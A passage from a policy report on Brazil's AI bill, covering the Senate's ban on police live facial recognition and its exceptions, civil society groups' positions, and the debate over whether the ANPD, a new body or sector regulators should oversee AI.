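Suppose that police install cameras in a city square and compare every passing face with photographs of wanted people. The Senate's text begins by prohibiting this, because the system identifies people at a distance, in real time and in a place open to the public. It then makes exceptions for:

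- criminal investigations, with a judge's prior authorisation, reasonable signs of guilt and no other way to obtain the proof, unless the offence is minor;
- searches for victims and missing people, or serious and imminent threats to life or physical safety;
- people caught committing a crime that carries more than two years in prison, if police notify a judge immediately;
- recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants or other restrictive court orders.

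The last exception covers the cameras in the square if the wanted people have warrants against them. Use of the cameras must still be proportionate and strictly necessary, and the responsible official must review the system's match.

The prohibition does not apply to unlocking a phone with one's face, because the phone checks whether a face matches the owner's and does not search a crowd. The high-risk list includes biometric systems that recognise emotions but excludes those whose only purpose is to confirm a specific person's identity. The bill does not mention phones, but face unlocking would most naturally fall into the residual group. The owner would still have the basic rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination.

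The police exceptions became easier to use as the bill developed. The original version required a separate federal law and judicial authorisation before police could use live recognition. Azevedo and colleagues pointed out that this made no sense for crimes in progress, since police cannot wait for a judge before making an arrest. The Senate's text resolves this by letting police act first and notify the judge afterwards, and it also drops the requirement for a separate law.

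Coalizão Direitos na Rede signed the letter of May 2024 with Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sights"), the campaign against police facial recognition that it had joined. The signatories asked Gomes to delete every exception. They argued that a camera used to find one suspect must scan everyone who passes, so none of the conditions protects the other passers-by. The Coalition repeated the request in 2025, adding that the exceptions would legalise much of what Brazilian police already do and that the bill did not specify which risk class or duties applied to these permitted uses.

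The Coalition's proposed wording became narrower over time. In 2023 it asked for a ban on biometric identification in public security, whether live or retrospective, as when police search old recordings. The wording it proposed in 2024 and 2025 covers only live identification. The 2025 version also limits the ban to public security, whereas the Senate's prohibition does not. Read literally, the 2025 version would remove the ban on shops using live identification for marketing, which the Coalition probably did not intend.

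The evidence of errors in facial recognition is serious. Azevedo and colleagues cite a police trial in Wales in which more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts pointed to innocent people. In Brazil, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its partners reported that police wrongly removed a football supporter from a stadium in Sergipe, after which the authorities there stopped using the system. Such cases support strict limits, but better software could reduce the errors. The objection to scanning everyone is the stronger argument for a complete ban, because it would apply even if the software made no mistakes. But a complete ban would also rule out using the technology to search for missing children, a drawback that the Coalition's proposals do not discuss.

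The signatories had also asked for a complete ban on autonomous weapons, which the April draft allowed under human control. The Senate's text includes the ban, but it may have little practical effect because the bill exempts systems developed and used only for national defence.

### Positions by group and date

The table gives each position with the text it addressed. "Not researched" does not mean that a group had no position.

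| Group | Date and text | Rights and liability | Risk classes | Police facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTS-FGV researchers | 2022, the 2020 bill | Keep LGPD standards; several liability regimes | Found the rules on risk assessment vague | Called facial recognition prone to bias |
| CTS-FGV | 2023 onwards, the AI bill | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Coalition | August 2023, original AI bill | Welcomed rights for all systems; doubts about liability | Supported classes; wanted more prohibitions | Ban live and retrospective use |
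| ITS Rio | May 2024, April draft | Not researched | Let sectors set risk levels from evidence | Not researched |
| Coalition, Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira and partners | May 2024, April draft | Not researched | Name high-risk uses in the law | Remove all exceptions to the ban on live use |
| ITS Rio | After September 2024, June draft | Not researched | Clearer categories and more flexibility | Not researched |
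| Data Privacy Brasil | December 2024, November draft | Supported the text despite setbacks for workers | Supported a risk-based approach | Not mentioned in its note |
| Coalition | 2025, Senate text | Human review for all systems; opt-out from training | Compulsory assessment; longer lists | Ban live use without exceptions |
| Data Privacy Brasil | September 2025, Senate text | Rights to object, to participate and not to be manipulated | Minimum method for impact assessments | Not researched |
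| InternetLab, own documents | The AI bill | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Coding Rights, own documents | The AI bill | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

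## Who should regulate AI

The AI bill would let the bodies that enforce it decide much of the detail and add uses to the high-risk list. Brazil could create a new authority for this work, assign it to the ANPD, which already enforces the LGPD, or leave it to the regulators of sectors such as health and banking. Under the Senate's text, sector regulators would supervise AI in their own fields, while the ANPD would coordinate them and supervise AI in areas that no sector regulator covers.

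### CTS-FGV's proposal for a licensing body

CTS-FGV had proposed something quite different before the Senate took up the subject. From 12 December 2019 to 2 March 2020, the science ministry held a public consultation on a national AI strategy. In its submission, the centre called for a specialised, independent body able to review and license algorithmic decision systems. Belli and colleagues, who later quoted the proposal, cite a 2020 policy paper by Ivar Hartmann and colleagues, *Regulação de Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*. The body would decide:

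- what kinds of audit could take place, and what technical and legal requirements applied in each case;
- which automated decisions to allow, judging each category of system by its risk to rights and its "intrinsic opacity";
- which decisions needed a fuller explanation or the possibility of human review;
- what technical standards organisations had to meet when developing or using AI.

Licensing lets a regulator stop a harmful system before anyone uses it, so people would not have to discover for themselves that an algorithm had treated them unfairly. But useful systems may have to wait for approval, and the regulator needs enough experts to judge them. CTS-FGV's version might require fewer decisions than licensing each system separately, since the body could allow or refuse whole categories at once.

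Other participants in the consultation also wanted a specific authority. In 2021, Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça, in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*, listed both CTS-FGV, where they worked, and ITS Rio among those who had suggested regulatory bodies, specific authorities or the use of existing structures, which are quite different ideas. ITS Rio's *Contribuições para a Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2020) cited a Harvard study that had found repeated support for a new organisation to set standards and good practices for AI, and said the Brazilian strategy should give guidance along these lines. This passage does not support CTS-FGV's proposal, because a body that sets standards would have much less power than one that grants licences.

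### The argument about the ANPD

The ministry adopted the strategy in April 2021. It contained 73 actions, but Belli and colleagues pointed out that it did not name anyone to carry out or oversee most of them. The ministry then set up a governance committee. The ANPD did not appear until the committee's fourth meeting, and it was not in the working group on legislation, regulation and ethical use, whose members included Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

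Belli and colleagues considered this a mistake because the LGPD already covered many AI systems but could not work without the ANPD's guidance. The law does not specify, for example, how a company can give people clear information about an automated decision when a system uses a vast number of variables. It also limits companies to data that are relevant and not excessive, which is hard to judge for AI. At the time, the ANPD had issued no advice on these questions.

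But they also doubted that the ANPD could do the job as it then stood. It had existed only since November 2020 and had recently grown from 36 to 72 staff, most of them on loan from other public bodies. Only two or three had a technical background, according to an unofficial estimate that ANPD staff gave the researchers in July 2022. The authority had also depended directly on the president's office until an executive order gave it autonomy that year.

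These criticisms do not amount to support for the ANPD as Brazil's AI regulator. Belli and colleagues still described an AI-specific regulator as useful, and complained that the 2020 bill did not create one with the necessary people, expertise and budget. A new body would have faced some of the same problems as the ANPD, because Brazil had few specialists for either to recruit. The article predates the Senate's plan for the ANPD, and it is unclear whether CTS-FGV has since backed the ANPD, a new body or neither.

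### Sector regulators with a coordinator

The jurists' commission held a panel on oversight on 13 May 2022, covering command and control, responsive regulation (in which regulators adapt their response to a company's conduct) and the debate over a regulatory body. Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists six speakers, including Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, Raquel Saraiva of the research institute IP.rec, and representatives of the business associations camara-e.net and Fecomercio. CTS-FGV and ITS Rio were not among them.

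A single regulator, whether new or the ANPD, would have to understand every use of AI. Palma (2025) argued in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* that no single authority could have the knowledge or budget to regulate systems as different as those that monitor dams, analyse clinical tests and control road traffic. Palma also saw a considerable risk of capture, in which companies gain influence over the agency that supervises them. Data Privacy Brasil commissioned the legal opinion, but the conclusions are Palma's own.

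Sector regulators know their industries and can follow new products more closely. Without a central body, though, they might adopt conflicting rules, and some businesses would have no regulator. Palma therefore supported a coordinator that writes general rules and regulates directly only where no sector authority exists.

This is roughly how the SIA, the system in the Senate's text, would work. The committee draft of 3 December 2024, in Gomes's *Complementação de voto*, gives it four parts:

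| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| ANPD | Coordinates the system, issues general rules and regulates activities with no sector authority |
| Sector authorities | Issue specific rules, inspect and punish in their own fields |
| CRIA, a council for regulatory cooperation | Suggests actions, carries out studies and holds public debates |
| CECIA, a committee of experts and scientists | Gives technical and scientific guidance |

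The Senate passed the bill a week later, and Palma describes the same basic structure in the passed text. The ANPD's general rules would bind the other authorities on some matters, including the procedure for algorithmic impact assessments. Data Privacy Brasil was worried about differences between sectors, and these binding rules could limit them.

Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus proposed removing the ANPD's authority over activities with no regulator of their own, which they saw as an undue concentration of power. Gomes kept it, arguing that it filled a gap and did not overlap with other authorities' powers.

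The opposite worry seems at least as serious, because the ANPD would coordinate regulators that do not answer to it, and a general rule will not clearly cover every dispute. Palma called the Senate's text excellent but proposed a shared agenda for new rules, joint decisions and ways to resolve conflicts between authorities.

### A complaint about a credit score

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of an automated credit score, and she suspects that the system penalises people from her neighbourhood. Under the December draft, she could complain to the ANPD, which would have to accept anonymous complaints and protect complainants' identities. The chapter on oversight does not specify when or how the ANPD must pass a complaint to another authority, and it leaves the authorities to agree on procedures for dividing the work.

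In this case the Central Bank, as the bank's regulator, would presumably take over. If the lender belonged to a sector with no regulator, the ANPD would handle the case itself, with full powers to inspect and punish. Either way, the ANPD would keep its powers under the LGPD, so it could examine the lender's use of her personal data.

The authorities would then have to find out how the score works. The draft provides for joint investigations of high-risk systems, but credit scoring is not on the Senate's high-risk list. The ANPD could still carry out or order an audit if the system produced "relevant legal effects". A loan refusal is arguably such an effect, though the bank might dispute this. The Coalition has asked for credit scoring to be returned to the list, which would settle the question.

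If there were signs that the system could cause irreparable harm, the ANPD could take preventive measures before the case ended, including a fine to force the bank to act. The bank could reach an agreement with the Central Bank to correct the problem. Without an agreement, it would have the right to defend itself before any penalty.

The possible penalties are a warning, a fine, publication of the offence, exclusion from regulatory sandboxes for up to five years, a ban on processing certain databases, and temporary or permanent suspension of the system. The draft mentions two limits for fines on companies, R$50 million per offence and 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil, but does not make clear how they combine. In setting the penalty, the authority would consider factors such as the harm done, the bank's good faith and whether it had offended before.

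The fine would not compensate the woman. She would probably have to sue for compensation, but the judge would have to shift the burden of proof to the bank if she was in a weak position or if the way the system worked made proof excessively difficult.

The effect of these powers would depend largely on how the authorities used them. The ANPD would first have to write rules on investigations and penalties, after a public consultation and an impact study, so enforcement might start well after the law took effect. Palma also notes that Brazilian regulators detect few offences and collect very little of the fines they impose. Many therefore negotiate settlements in which companies make investments that benefit the public instead of paying.

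### What the groups have asked for

CTS-FGV made the most specific request, asking for a new, independent body to regulate AI. The Coalition left the choice of regulator open in its June 2022 submission. It had campaigned for the creation of the ANPD, but this does not show that it wanted the ANPD to regulate AI.

ITS Rio's May 2024 proposal to let each sector set risk levels would give sector regulators a larger role. It is compatible with the SIA, but also with a weaker coordinator or none. According to Senado Federal, Ronaldo Lemos of ITS Rio took part in a Senate hearing on self-regulation and good practices in September 2024, but this does not show that ITS Rio preferred self-regulation to a public authority.

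Data Privacy Brasil seems to have accepted the SIA. It supported the Senate's draft of 28 November 2024 as a whole. In its questions to Palma, it took the ANPD's coordinating role as given, asking how to prevent regulators' work from overlapping and whether Congress should amend the law on regulatory agencies to strengthen that role. These questions are weaker evidence of its position than a statement under its own name.

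The December draft gives civil society little formal power. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed adding three representatives of business confederations to the SIA. Gomes rejected the proposal because the system was meant to coordinate public bodies, not to represent different sectors of society. The same reasoning would exclude digital rights groups. The cooperation council, CRIA, is supposed to work with civil society, but the draft reserves no seats for civil society groups, and the council could only advise.

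This falls short of what the CTS-FGV researchers wanted from AI governance. Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça had called broad participation by civil society, universities and business essential, because a group with similar views might miss some of the risks. Belli and colleagues later found that about two thirds of the participants at the first meeting of the strategy's governance committee came from government and business associations. The researchers had tried to get access to the meetings but received no reply. Reserved seats would make it harder for a ministry to choose all the participants, though they would not guarantee influence.

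| Group | Date | Position on the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| CTS-FGV | 2020 | New independent body with power to license systems |
| CTS-FGV researchers | 2021–2022 | Involve the ANPD; adequate resources and broad participation; a specific AI regulator still useful |
| ITS Rio | March 2020 | Strategy should give guidance on a body that sets standards |
| ITS Rio | May 2024 | Sectors should set risk levels; choice of coordinator not established |
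| Coalition | June 2022 | Undecided about a new authority |
| Data Privacy Brasil | 2024–2025 | Supported a draft that included the SIA; sought advice on improving coordination |
| InternetLab | – | Not established |
| Coding Rights | – | Not established |

The ANPD also published a preliminary analysis of the bill in July 2023 and a technical note that October. In a document dated 7 May 2024, the day before ITS Rio's note, ANPD (2024) set its proposed wording, including a new definition of an AI system, beside the Senate committee's draft. The ANPD stood to gain powers from the bill, so it was not neutral about who should have them.

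### Developments since the Senate vote

The ANPD has changed since the CTS-FGV researchers criticised it. By late 2025 it had become an agency, the Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados, and kept its initials. The new status may ease concerns about its independence, but it does not show whether the agency has the staff and budget to coordinate AI oversight, and the 2022 figures are too old to show this.

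CGI.br, the internet steering committee, has supported the Senate's general model. Its *Nota pública sobre PL 2.338/2023 e regulação de sistemas de IA*, from around November 2025, accepts the ANPD as coordinator of the SIA but insists that the system respect the legal powers of sector regulators. It also calls for proportionate rules for parts of the AI industry that have no regulator. This position is close to Palma's, though CGI.br does not represent the digital rights groups.

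At a CGI.br meeting in January 2026, Bia Barbosa regretted that Congress had not yet passed the bill but thought there was still time to improve the committee's contribution. She also stressed the need to secure approval of the most fundamental points already won, according to the minutes (CGI.br, 2026). In a public note, CGI.br asked the Chamber to give people enough time to study and respond to the rapporteur's new text between its publication and the final vote. It mentioned this request again in a technical note on the bill in March 2026.

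CGI.br has also written a note on Bill 6237/2025, which concerns AI governance. The Chamber will need to ensure that this bill and the SIA do not give the same bodies conflicting duties. The rapporteur had not finished the text on the main bill as of June 2026, so the Senate's version remains the best guide to the SIA, though the Chamber may adopt a different one.

In the meantime, existing regulators are dealing with AI. The law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Brazil* describes the ANPD as the main regulator, or one of several, when an AI system processes personal data. In mid-2026, TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* reported that the securities regulator, CVM, was treating AI governance as a strategic priority. The longer Congress takes, the more of these regulators' own rules and practices the SIA will have to coordinate.
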